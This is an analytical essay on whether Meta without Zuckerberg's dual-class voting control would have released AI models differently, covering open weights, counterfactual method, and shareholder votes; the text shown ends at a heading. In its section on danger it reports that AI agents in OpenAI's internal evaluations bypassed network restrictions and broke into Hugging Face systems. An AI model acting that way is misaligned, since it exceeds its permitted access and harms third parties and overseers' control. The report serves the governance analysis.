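# Would a widely held Meta have chosen different AI release and risk policies?

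## How Meta is controlled and which AI decisions are in question

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. About 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in December 2025, and its revenue that year was $201 billion, according to its proxy statement to shareholders, *Schedule 14A Information* (2026). Meta is also among the largest developers of artificial intelligence. It trains general-purpose models that write text and code and increasingly carry out tasks for users, and it expects to spend at least $135 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other equipment, according to the Singapore news channel CNA (2026). Mark Zuckerberg founded the company in 2004, has been its chief executive ever since and has chaired its board since 2012.

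Most listed companies give every share one vote. Meta has dual-class shares, meaning that one class carries more votes than another, so Zuckerberg can win any ordinary shareholder vote on his own although he owns only about 13% of the company. Since 2023 Meta has given away some of its strongest AI models, spent heavily to recruit researchers for a new "superintelligence" unit, and then kept its newer flagship models proprietary. Whether Zuckerberg's control made this conduct more or less dangerous depends on what Meta would have done if its shares had carried equal votes and its board could have removed him.

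### Two classes of share

Meta's Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, mostly through a trust and several holding companies. Any Class B share he sells becomes a Class A share. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg weighed leaving California over the wealth tax*, explains that many companies impose this condition so that outsiders cannot buy control from a founder who wants cash.

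According to CNA, Zuckerberg held 341.2 million Class B shares and 1.2 million Class A shares on 1 October 2026. These made up 13.4% of Meta's equity, so the company had about 2.55 billion shares in total. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice filed that month, 315.8 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, carried 56.1% of the votes, so there were about 5.63 billion votes in total.

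| Holder | Shares (millions) | Votes (millions) | Part of equity | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Class B | 341.2 | 3,412 | 13.4% | 60.6% |
| Zuckerberg, Class A | 1.2 | 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Outside shareholders | about 2,210 | about 2,220 | 86.6% | 39.4% |

If every outside shareholder voted against him, he would still win by about 3.4 billion votes to 2.2 billion.

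More generally, if a founder holds all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction *b* of all shares, he has 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*) of the votes. This gives just under 61% when *b* is 13.4%, and one half when *b* is one eleventh, or 9.1%. Zuckerberg could therefore sell about 109 million shares, a little under a third of his stake, before losing his majority. Alternatively, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares before he lost it. Gerut estimated that Meta could have raised about $700 billion this way. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of it* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a committee of independent directors examined the matter in 2026 and concluded that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control".

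According to Gerut, Zuckerberg's voting power was 53.7% in 2013, and share buybacks helped to lift it to the present 60.6%. When Meta buys back its own Class A shares, they no longer carry votes, so the total number of votes shrinks while Zuckerberg's own votes stay the same. At today's figures, a purchase of 100 million Class A shares would raise him from 60.6% to about 61.7%. New shares have the opposite effect, and Meta issues many of them because it pays its staff partly in stock. For years the buybacks offset these new shares. The conversion rule has also raised his share of the votes, since each Class B share that another early holder sold lost nine of its ten votes. By April 2026 Zuckerberg held 99.8% of Class B shares.

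The AI spending has interrupted this pattern. Meta bought back $26.3 billion of Class A stock in 2025, but Gerut notes that by October 2026 it had gone four straight quarters without buying any, while recording $21 billion in stock-based pay in the first nine months of the year. Zuckerberg's share of the votes has fallen only slightly so far, from 60.8% in April to 60.6% in October.

With one vote per share, Zuckerberg would have 13.4% of the votes and would still be the largest single shareholder. The biggest outside holder in Meta's April table was the fund manager BlackRock, with 157.8 million shares. Those shares carry 2.8% of the votes today and would carry about 6% under that rule.

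### What the majority decides and what it leaves to others

Meta's shareholders elect the whole board every year by plurality, so the nominees with the most votes fill the seats and withheld votes have no effect. Zuckerberg holds more than 60% of the votes, so he can fill every seat. Other resolutions need a majority of the votes cast, with both share classes counted together, so he decides those too. The May 2026 ballot covered the election of twelve directors, the choice of auditor and ten shareholder requests, including requests for equal votes per share, a report on Meta's use of data in AI, and a data-protection assessment of its chatbots. The board opposed all ten.

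He can also approve changes to the company's charter, which sets the rights of each class of share. On 20 October 2026, seven of the holding companies through which he votes approved a new charter by written consent, and Meta told its other shareholders that it would hold no meeting and was not asking for their votes. The change would create non-voting Class C shares, which Meta has promised not to issue while shareholders' lawsuits over them continue (Fakti, *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*, 2026). The law also required the board to adopt the new charter and recommend it before shareholders could approve it.

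Zuckerberg runs Meta because the board made him chief executive. His votes alone do not entitle him to the job, and Meta's executive officers serve at the board's discretion. Eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 count as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Formally, those eleven could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote all of them out at the next annual election.

The full board, which met eight times in 2025, oversees strategic risk and planning for the chief executive's succession. A risk and strategy committee, which the board created in June 2025 and which met twice that year, reviews priorities in technology and product development. An audit and privacy committee oversees whether products, including generative AI, comply with the law. Senior managers identify and assess the main risks and report on them to the directors. Meta does not list approving particular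 model releases among either committee's duties. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, wrote to shareholders that the board had actively overseen AI strategy, including investment in talent, the development of frontier models and "key strategic and financial transactions". He did not say whether any director objected.

Shareholders do not vote on model releases, hiring or data-centre budgets at Meta, and they would not if every share carried equal votes. Zuckerberg decides these matters as chief executive, subject to any resistance from his managers and directors. His voting majority affects the decisions indirectly, by protecting him from dismissal by shareholders or directors who dislike his choices. Without that majority, he would probably still have been chief executive and initially proposed the same things, but shareholders or directors could have stopped him afterwards.

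### Open-weight releases

Several of the disputed decisions concern the form in which Meta released a model. A large language model consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training to improve its performance. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). These developers can refuse requests, look for signs of abuse, close accounts, fix faults, or switch the model off.

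An open-weight release is the publication of the file itself, so that anyone can run the model and modify it. Researchers can then examine the model directly, and small companies can build on it without depending on the developer. Other users can retrain it on their own machines, and a modest amount of retraining can remove the refusals that the developer built in, for instance to requests for help with malware. (Meta has usually called its Llama models "open source", although its licences restricted some uses.)

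A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can take down its own download page and forbid certain uses in a licence, but existing copies keep working, and nobody has to install a corrected version. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first large release, only to researchers who applied for them. Within weeks, someone had posted the files online for everybody.

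This limits what any shareholder or director could achieve by objecting late. Investors who dislike a budget can press for a smaller one next year, and a board that dislikes a product on Meta's own servers can order managers to withdraw it. But objections made after an open-weight release can affect only the next model. To prevent a release, directors would need much more than the legal power to replace the chief executive. They would have to hear of the release beforehand, understand the risk and be willing to say no.

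### The decisions

The decisions in question run from early 2023 to the autumn of 2026.

- February 2023: Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first widely used language model, to approved researchers.
- July 2023 to 2024: Meta published the weights of Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) for general download and allowed most commercial use.
- April 2025: Meta published the weights of Llama 4, the last main generation under the Llama name.
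- June 2025 and the months after: Meta took a large stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited researchers from rival laboratories.
- April 2026: Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's unit, and kept its weights private.
- August 2026: Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model from the same family, with open weights.
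- September 2026: Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user, after a delay of several months that Zuckerberg ascribed to safety and security.
- 12 October 2026: Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as the company's most capable models. Developers reach the first through an API, and subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use the second.

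In a post on 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had held Muse back, but Meta uses that name for both its models and its agent. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) took this to mean a model. He most likely meant the agent, because the models all have a second name (Spark, Glimmer, Wonder), while plain "Muse" is the agent, which launched that same month, as KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* makes clear. Postponing a service that Meta runs on its own computers is a different decision from withholding a file that it could not recall once released. The only evidence for the length of the delay and the reason for it is Zuckerberg's own account, which he gave while other laboratories were under pressure to slow down.

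Muse Wonder, the last of these models, makes the earlier choices about openness matter more. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full 56 points on its index of model ability, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Meta's strongest model was thus close to the best in the world in October 2026, and publishing its weights would have put that level of ability beyond anybody's control. According to the same report, Meta fitted Wonder with its strongest safeguards yet against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse, under internal rules called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. A different board might also have written such rules differently.

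For each entry, the question is whether people with the power to overrule Zuckerberg would have refused the decision, delayed it or changed its terms. The answer may differ between decisions. Meta gave up control over a technology when it published Llama's weights, but kept control when it kept Muse Spark private and held back the Muse agent. If Zuckerberg's votes protected him when he gave models away, they may also have protected him when he waited. Without them, directors worried about losing customers to OpenAI or Google could have pressed him to launch the agent months earlier.

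## What counts as a widely held Meta, a blocked decision and added danger

A company is widely held if no shareholder has enough votes to decide elections alone. Meta could have become widely held if its voting rules had changed, with or without a stronger board, or if Zuckerberg had lost control a decade before the first Llama model. Shareholders or directors could have held him back only if he had lost his majority of the votes, and who gained power over him would have depended on how he lost it.

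### Who could have stopped Zuckerberg

In the equal-vote version, every Meta share has one vote from January 2023, the month before Meta offered LLaMA to researchers. Zuckerberg remains chief executive and chair, with about 13% of the votes. BlackRock and Vanguard are the largest managers of index funds, which hold shares in nearly every big company. BlackRock would have about 6% of the votes. Vanguard last reported its holding in February 2024, when it had about 186 million shares, or 7.3% of the total. It no longer appears in Meta's ownership table because its subsidiaries now report separately. On these somewhat dated figures, the two managers together would have roughly as many votes as Zuckerberg.

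If each Meta share had one vote, Zuckerberg could win a majority with about half the outside support he received in May 2026. About 79% of outside votes backed his election then, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's recount of the ballot without his shares. Its percentages imply that outside shareholders cast about 1.54 billion votes. At that turnout, his own shares would make up 18% of the votes, and he would need 39% of the outside votes for a majority. Since withheld votes have no effect at Meta, opponents would have to nominate rival directors and win more than 61% of the outside votes for them.

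Shareholders in the equal-vote version could therefore replace the board once a year, and directors who no longer owed their seats to Zuckerberg could dismiss him between elections. The threat of dismissal would have varied with the share price. According to Meta, $100 invested in its shares at the end of 2020 was worth $44 at the end of 2022 and $130 a year later. The same investment in a group of comparable companies was worth $92 at the end of 2022. Investors would probably have been most willing to rebel in early 2023, around when Meta released LLaMA, and much less willing when it released Llama 3 in April 2024.

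The independent-board version adds an independent chair and a board able and willing to dismiss the chief executive. These directors could refuse a budget, require Zuckerberg to bring them each release before publication, and replace him at any time. This version also needs equal votes, because Zuckerberg could otherwise vote out a hostile board at the next annual election. Meta's actual directors already have the legal power to dismiss him, so most of the difference is in their willingness to use it. A board unwilling to do so could still defer to a founder whose shares had nearly tripled in value in a year.

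In the early-change version, Zuckerberg loses voting control soon after the 2012 IPO. Other people would then have chosen Meta's directors, and perhaps its chief executive, for ten years before LLaMA, so nobody can say who would have had the power to stop a model release by then.

### Judging a history that did not happen

Nobody can observe any of these companies, so claims about them need another standard of proof. The most influential one in philosophy comes from David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Lewis ordered all the ways the world might have been by how closely they resemble the actual world. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is then true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C.

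Resemblance to the actual world can be a misleading measure, as the philosopher Kit Fine showed in 1975. If President Nixon had pressed a button that launched nuclear missiles, there would presumably have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and a short circuit stopped the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the kinds of resemblance. Avoiding large breaches of natural law mattered most, then matching actual history exactly over as much of space and time as possible. Rough likeness in particular events, such as the absence of a war, counted for little or nothing.

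It would be the same mistake to conclude that a widely held Meta would have released Llama 2 on schedule just because that outcome is closer to the actual 2023 than one in which directors stopped the release. One has to keep history fixed until January 2023, change the voting rule to equal votes, and work forward from what is known about investors, directors and Zuckerberg.

Adding a detail to the hypothetical change can also reverse the answer. A dry match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if the room had also lacked oxygen. Likewise, Meta might have published Llama 2 if its shares had carried equal votes, but might have refused if it had also had a determined board. Both claims could be true, so anyone judging the effect of Zuckerberg's control has to say which version they mean.

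Lewis's theory gives little help in choosing between rival stories about a particular company. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed more practical tests in 1996. A counterfactual should state the change and its effect clearly, alter as few established facts as possible, and rest on assumptions consistent with the change and with one another. It should also agree with well-supported theories and statistics and have consequences that can be checked in the real world. Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) adds that confidence should fall as the chain of events grows longer, and that later events may return history to its old course. If directors had stopped Llama 2 in July 2023, for example, pressure from rivals might have led them to approve something similar by the winter.

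The equal-vote version does well on most of these tests. It changes one rule on one date, leaves Meta's staff, computers and competitors as they were, and takes effect only a month before the first disputed decision. Its weakness is that it never came close to happening, because Zuckerberg could defeat any proposal for equal votes by himself. Levy prefers changes that nearly occurred, such as Al Gore winning the American presidency in 2000. Zuckerberg would most likely have given up his voting majority only after a scandal or financial collapse, which would itself have altered Meta's AI work.

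The philosopher Virmajoki (2020) addresses this difficulty in *Squeezing Water out of Stones* with an example about breakfast. Virmajoki ate oatmeal and wonders what would have happened if there had been none in the kitchen. The most likely reason for having none is a missed shopping trip, which would have meant no bread either. But the question is about oatmeal, so one should remove the oatmeal and leave the bread. In the same way, the equal-vote version removes Zuckerberg's extra votes without a scandal. Virmajoki concedes that in complex cases evidence becomes scarcer as one holds more things fixed, and few founders lose control while everything else at the company stays the same.

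The independent-board version is harder to keep consistent. Meta's shares lost 64% in 2022, so a board willing to dismiss Zuckerberg would need some reason for having kept him into January 2023. Perhaps it trusted his plan for recovery, but then it might have trusted him about Llama too. Levy recalls a similar problem in the work of the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that without railways the American economy would have developed substitutes, including the motor car. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that the technology behind the car would also have made railways possible. Fogel's assumption undermined his case for a world without railways, and an assumption that explains the board's patience with Zuckerberg in 2022 could likewise undermine its independence in 2023.

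Almost every test counts against the early-change version. Facebook, as Meta was then called, opened its AI research laboratory in December 2013 and agreed to buy WhatsApp in February 2014. In this version, other people would already have held the votes by then, and they might have sold the company to a larger one or refused to pay for a laboratory with no product. Predicting what this company would have done with Llama requires assuming that it stayed independent, built the laboratory, kept its researchers, turned to large language models and trained one good enough to matter. If each of these five steps were 80% likely given the ones before it, all five together would be only 33% likely.

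Levy makes the same objection to the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have prevented the Cold War. Whatever made the Soviet Union democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the result to democracy. The early-change version is therefore the least informative of the three. It does raise the possibility that Meta's AI laboratory would not have existed without founder control, which matters when judging how much Meta affected the race. But it gives almost no guidance on what directors would have done with a finished model.

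Tetlock and Belkin also worried that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. People who distrust founders will imagine prudent directors in Zuckerberg's place, while people who distrust stock markets will imagine directors who care only about the next quarter. The remedy is to check these assumptions against real votes, real boards and the behaviour of widely held rivals, although Virmajoki doubts that such tests can ever settle disputes between the schools.

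### What it means to block a decision

Directors block a release most clearly by vetoing it, so that Meta never publishes the model. They may instead delay the release or approve it with conditions. Managers may also never propose a release because they expect directors to refuse it.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) examine who inside a company can stop the training or release of a model, and they do not count a right to recommend a stop or request a delay. They argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand, which fits open-weight releases well. But they also hold that the number of decisions changed after a challenge reveals more about control than the number stopped. Counting only vetoes would miss most of what an effective board does.

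How much a delay achieves depends on the product. If an agent runs on Meta's own computers, Meta can use six more months to repair it, and can still withdraw it later if the repair fails. The same delay before an open-weight release allows more testing, but Meta still loses control of the weights once it publishes them. Other developers may also have published something comparable by then, which would make Meta's release matter less.

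Conditions on a model's release work only if somebody can enforce them. Meta's restriction of LLaMA to approved researchers lasted only weeks. A licence that forbids harmful uses has the same defect, since people who intend harm can ignore it. Directors would have done better to set conditions that had to be met before publication, such as requiring outside tests, the removal of dangerous material from the training data, or a smaller model.

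A board's minutes don't record proposals that managers never made. Directors who have never refused a proposal may be inattentive, or they may be so demanding that managers bring them only what they will approve. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim, which is sensible when a laboratory is asking the public to trust it. But applying that standard to Meta's history would undercount the influence of a board whose managers anticipated its wishes. What managers at comparable companies proposed is better evidence.

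Managers who expect directors to complain about lost customers may also be less cautious and never suggest waiting. If a board had overruled Zuckerberg's decision to postpone the Muse agent, that would also count as a blocked decision, even though the product would have come out sooner.

### Danger, and the example of Llama 2

Added danger is the expected external harm from Meta as it is, minus the expected external harm from one of the other versions. External harm is damage to people outside the company that the company does not pay for. The comparison matters because some harm would have happened anyway. If another developer had published an equally capable model in the same month, Llama would have added little to the total, even if criminals chose Llama.

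The most direct part of the danger is misuse of released models, for fraud or malware for example. Keeping the weights private reduces this risk, but may do nothing about a second one, that the race between laboratories speeds up. Meta can speed up the race by spending, hiring and releasing strong models, which give rivals reason to hurry, but it has less power to slow the race down. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

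Weak safety practices inside a company can cause harm even if its model weights stay in-house. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Even if Meta published nothing, it would still have to guard against such failures.

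The last part of the added danger is losing anyone who can stop a mistake. After an open-weight release, nobody can stop one, whoever holds the votes. For models on Meta's own servers, Zuckerberg can order a halt at once, perhaps faster than a divided board could. But if he is the one who is mistaken, nobody inside Meta can overrule him for long. An independent board would reduce that danger only if its directors learned of the problem in time, and the engineers at OpenAI did not recognise theirs for two months.

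Llama 2 shows how much depends on these definitions. Suppose that the directors in the independent-board version had held it back for six months of outside testing and then published it. Or suppose that they had kept the weights private and sold access through an API. The likely effects, compared with what Meta did, would be roughly these:

| | Six months of tests, then publication | Private weights and paid access |
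|---|---|---|
| Did directors block the release? | Only if delays and conditions count | Yes, by a veto |
| Misuse | Lower for six months, perhaps slightly lower afterwards | Lower |
| Race between laboratories | Little change | Could speed up or slow down |
| Safety practice inside Meta | Better, if managers act on the tests | Uncertain |
| Ability to stop a mistake | Lost six months later | Kept by Meta |

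The effect of paid access on the race is the hardest to predict. Meta would have stopped giving rivals and start-ups a free model to build on, which might have slowed some of them. It would also have competed with OpenAI and Google for paying customers, which would have given it a new reason to train larger models quickly. Someone who cares mainly about misuse would conclude that Zuckerberg's control made Meta more dangerous, because it allowed the open release. But if competition for customers would have sped up the laboratories more than Llama's free weights did, someone who cares mainly about the race could conclude that his control made Meta safer.

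## What Meta's outside shareholders have voted for

People who think Zuckerberg's control made Meta more dangerous usually assume that its other shareholders would have been more cautious about AI. The most direct test of that assumption is how those shareholders vote each year on proposals about AI, child safety and Meta's voting rules. Meta's published totals include Zuckerberg's votes, so one has to subtract his to see how the others voted.

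### Requests that do not bind the board

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor puts on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. Under American securities rules, anyone who has held a modest amount of stock for long enough can submit one, and the sponsors are often religious orders, small ethical funds or campaign groups. Most proposals are advisory. Delaware law, under which Meta is incorporated, leaves running a company to its directors, so sponsors "request" or "urge" something, usually a report, and the board may ignore the proposal even if it passes.

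At most companies, a board that ignores a majority vote takes some risk, because shareholders can vote against the directors a year later. Large funds own shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every ballot, so many buy advice from proxy advisers, the largest of which are ISS and Glass Lewis. Before Meta's 2025 meeting, Glass Lewis advised its clients to withhold their votes from director Tony Xu because Meta had not implemented a shareholder proposal. Xu kept his seat, as every Meta nominee does when Zuckerberg votes for them.

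Abstentions and "broker non-votes" do not affect the result of a proposal at Meta. A broker non-vote arises when a broker holds shares for a client who has sent no instructions.

### Taking out Zuckerberg's votes

At the meeting on 27 May 2026, shareholders cast 1,312.7 million votes for giving every share one vote and 3,647.7 million against, or 26.5% support, according to Meta's notice of the results, *Form 8-K* (2026). According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg held 341,823,978 Class B shares and 639,347 Class A shares, which gave him 3,418.9 million votes, or 69% of the votes cast on the question.

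Zuckerberg must have cast his 3.4 billion votes against all ten shareholder proposals, because none received more than 1,347 million votes in favour and abstentions never exceeded 35 million. Without his votes, the proposal for equal votes would have had 228.8 million votes against it and 1,312.7 million in favour, or 85.2% support.

The same subtraction works for every proposal Zuckerberg opposed. Outside shareholders cast about 31% of the votes, so their support is roughly 3.2 times the published percentage, and a proposal with more than about 15.5% of the official vote has won a majority of the outside vote. The results agree with the newsletter *Meta AGM Results*. For 2025, the table below subtracts all Class B votes present at the meeting, almost all of them Zuckerberg's, from the totals in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025).

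| Request | 2025, published | 2025, outside votes | 2026, published | 2026, outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 25.8% | 82% | 26.5% | 85% |
| Annual vote on executive pay | not on ballot | not on ballot | 27.1% | 87% |
| Results by share class | 20.6% | 66% | 20.1% | 65% |
| Report on child safety | 13.4% | 43% | not on ballot | not on ballot |
| Report on data collection and advertising | 10.9% | 35% | not on ballot | not on ballot |
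| Report on use of data in AI | 9.9% | 32% | 10.2% | 33% |
| Report on deepfakes and child exploitation | 6.5% | 21% | not on ballot | not on ballot |
| Data-protection assessment of AI chatbots | not on ballot | not on ballot | 6.6% | 21% |
| Report on linking pay to child safety | not on ballot | not on ballot | 3.4% | 11% |

About 30% of outside votes went unused in 2026 because their holders neither voted nor instructed their brokers. Even if all of those holders had voted against the proposal for equal votes, 60% of all outside votes would still have been in favour. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), which made the proposal, argued that Zuckerberg's votes had shielded managers from accountability for repeated governance failures. Its ballot statement put outside support in 2025 at 88%, which is too high, since removing every Class B vote leaves 82%.

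### More power, but few limits on AI

Outside shareholders want the power to overrule Zuckerberg, but most have not voted for limits on AI. The AI proposals put to them in 2025 and 2026 asked for information instead. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, wanted an annual report on the risks to Meta and to public welfare from improper use of outside data in building and running AI. Two thirds of outside votes were against it. Mercy Investment Services, which invests for a Catholic order, wanted an assessment of Meta's practice of using people's conversations with its chatbots to choose which ads to show them. Almost four fifths of outside votes were against that proposal. The board responded to both that Meta already reviewed these risks and published enough about them.

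Investors who reject a report on AI seem unlikely to accept limits on AI, since a report costs the company very little.

Child safety is the closest thing to a counterexample. By its sponsors' count, a request for a report on the subject won 53.8% of outside votes in 2023 and 59.1% in 2024. Support fell to 43% in 2025. The 2026 proposal instead asked directors to study whether to tie executives' pay to child safety, and only 11% backed it. Many investors may have cared about child safety but thought the board should decide pay.

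In May 2024 outside shareholders also voted on a proposal to let the lead independent director add items to the board's agenda even if Zuckerberg objected. SHARE, the Canadian shareholder campaign group that made the proposal, reported that almost 60% of shareholders who were not insiders voted in favour. The change would have given the board a little independence, and it matters more for model releases than most of the other proposals because directors cannot stop a release they never discuss.

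If every Meta share had carried one vote, Zuckerberg's opponents would have needed about 61% of the outside vote to pass a proposal, as in a contested election. The child-safety report and the agenda proposal would therefore both have fallen just short in 2024, despite their outside majorities. The proposals to publish results by share class and to hold an annual vote on pay would have passed. The AI data report would have received about 27% of all votes.

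Outside shareholders do sometimes oppose management. In 2025 about 79% of the outside vote went against Meta's new plan for paying staff in stock. Glass Lewis had recommended rejecting the plan because of its "evergreen" provisions, which typically add shares to a plan every year without a further vote. If all shares had carried equal votes, the plan would have failed by a wide margin, weeks before Meta began its expensive recruitment of AI researchers. Meta would probably have proposed another plan without those provisions, so the effect on hiring might have been slight. In 2026 John Elkann, a director who had attended only about 70% of meetings, received less than 45% of outside votes. Marc Andreessen received 87%, up from 56% a year earlier.

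These investors objected to the dilution of their shares and probably to poor attendance. Their complaints about AI also tended to be financial. In its case for equal votes, NorthStar listed the October 2025 fall in Meta's share price among the company's failures and blamed it on alarm over AI spending. NorthStar did not mention the release of model weights there.

### What the advisers recommended

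Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, recommended one vote per share at the 2025 meeting, saying this "generally operates as a safeguard for common shareholders". It also supported publishing results by share class and holding an annual vote on pay instead of the board's choice of one every three years. But it recommended re-electing Zuckerberg. A fund that followed all of this advice would have tried to gain power over him while keeping him in office, which is roughly how outside shareholders voted as a whole.

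Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) explains why proposals on AI get less support than proposals for equal voting rights. Investors expect more from directors on AI than they used to, but they are reluctant to override a board unless the sponsor has identified a clear problem and offered a sensible solution. Proposals for equal voting rights easily meet that standard because most large investors have settled views on the issue. Proposals on AI risk have more difficulty meeting it because outsiders seldom know what went wrong inside a laboratory or which remedy would work.

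### Amazon and Alphabet

Comparing Meta with other companies helps show whether its investors are unusual. Amazon's shares carry one vote each, so its published results need no such correction. Alphabet, which owns Google, has ten-vote shares like Meta's, and its founders held 52.9% of the votes at the 2026 meeting. If the founders opposed a proposal, its support among outside shareholders was at least 2.1 times the published figure, and somewhat more in practice because some outsiders did not vote.

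The request for a report on AI data received 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet in 2026, or at least 26% of the outside vote. A proposal to put the board's audit committee formally in charge of overseeing AI received 3.7%, or at least 8% of the outside vote. It was one of the few proposals at any of the companies to change who was responsible for AI rather than request a report, and it received less support than the report requests. Amazon's shareholders gave almost no support to an advisory council on AI that would have represented workers.

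Amazon's most popular AI proposal, on how data centres affect its climate targets, won 18.4% of the vote. A similar proposal at Meta won 6.9%, or 22% of outside votes. Amazon's shareholders could have passed their proposal, but they were no more supportive than Meta's outside shareholders.

Average published support for AI proposals at the three companies was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The average fell in 2026 because sponsors had added other, less popular requests. Proposals that came back that year did about as well as before, so the fall does not mean that investors lost interest. Support for the AI data report went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, and support for the climate proposal at Amazon slipped from 20.1% to 18.4%.

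### What the votes may miss

The votes may understate concern about AI because everyone knows Zuckerberg will win. Investors have little reason to study a proposal that cannot pass, and sponsors have little reason to draft it carefully. But the proposal for equal votes was just as certain to fail, and it got 85%. Certain defeat may reduce support more for proposals on unfamiliar subjects, where a fund has to form a view from scratch. There is some evidence against this from Amazon, but only on data centres and the climate.

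Large funds also tend to defer to management, and a few of them hold enough shares to decide the outside vote. BlackRock and FMR, the parent of the fund manager Fidelity, last reported that together they could vote about 271 million Meta shares. If both opposed the AI data report in 2026, they could have given it an outside majority by changing sides, since that required about 262 million votes to switch. The result is therefore poor evidence of what millions of savers think. But the funds' influence does little to support the idea that a widely held Meta would have been more cautious, because the same funds would have held the same shares if every share had one vote. Their deference would have protected Zuckerberg then too, unless knowing that their votes could decide the matter had made them more willing to oppose him.

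Some funds may prefer private pressure to public votes. Meta reported meetings with more than 50 shareholders, who together held about 40% of its shares, and listed AI among the main subjects. It did not disclose what they asked for. If they wanted stricter rules on releases, their votes would understate their concern. They may instead have asked about the return on data centres.

American regulation has also become less favorable to shareholder proposals. Companies used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, but in November 2025 the staff announced that they would largely stop reviewing these requests. Glass Lewis found that four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, while none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Meta did not try to exclude any in 2026, so the change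 did not directly remove any proposals from its ballot, although it may have discouraged sponsors from filing them.

The political climate matters more for Llama, because Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3 in 2023 and 2024, when the child-safety report was still winning a majority of outside shareholders' votes. A proposal on model releases might have done better then than the AI proposals did in 2025 and 2026. But child safety had already brought Meta lawsuits and political trouble, and open-weight models had not caused comparable problems.

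None of the proposals in 2025 or 2026 dealt with open weights or catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and this is the most serious gap in the evidence. The AI data proposal mentioned that Meta's models were "somewhat open source", but only to describe how the company made money. So outside shareholders have never rejected a limit on open releases. The nearest evidence is their votes on data and chatbots, where the danger to Meta itself is easier to see because regulators can fine it and users can leave. If most investors would not ask for a report on those risks, they would probably have been even less willing to restrict a release that mainly harmed people outside the company. That inference is weaker for diversified investors, because the release might also harm other companies they own shares in.

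## Which risks investors avoid and which they ignore

Outside shareholders have never voted on an open-weight release, so we have to compare what they could lose from one with what a hired manager or a founder could lose.

An AI release can cause three kinds of loss. It can reduce Meta's own profits, for example if customers ignore the model or a regulator fines the company. It can lower the value of the whole stock market, as a severe AI-assisted attack on banks or power grids might. And it can cause external harm, such as fraud against people who own no shares and have never used a Meta product. One event can cause all three, but someone who protects Meta's profits may do nothing to prevent external harm. The claim that dispersed investors are more cautious than a founder is therefore too vague unless it specifies the risk.

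### Why a diversified investor tolerates trouble at one company

If Meta makes up 3% of an index fund and its shares lose a fifth of their value, the fund loses 0.6%. The fund may recover some of that if Meta's customers move to another company it holds, such as Alphabet or Microsoft. A diversified investor therefore has little reason to fear a bad year at Meta, and good reason to want Meta to take any gamble that makes money on average. If several companies in the fund gamble on different approaches to AI, the fund will own shares in whichever one succeeds, and it comes out ahead if that company's gains exceed what they all spent.

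Losses across the whole market are different because investors cannot avoid them by choosing different shares. Suppose a release had a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that destroyed $10 trillion of other companies' value. The expected loss to people who own the whole market would be $10 billion. People who owned only Meta could lose no more than their shares were worth, which is about $1.5 trillion at the share price implied by Gerut's estimate of what Meta could raise. Their expected loss would therefore be at most $1.5 billion, and a board that cared only about Meta would approve the release for any expected profit above $1.5 billion.

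### Why hired managers play safe

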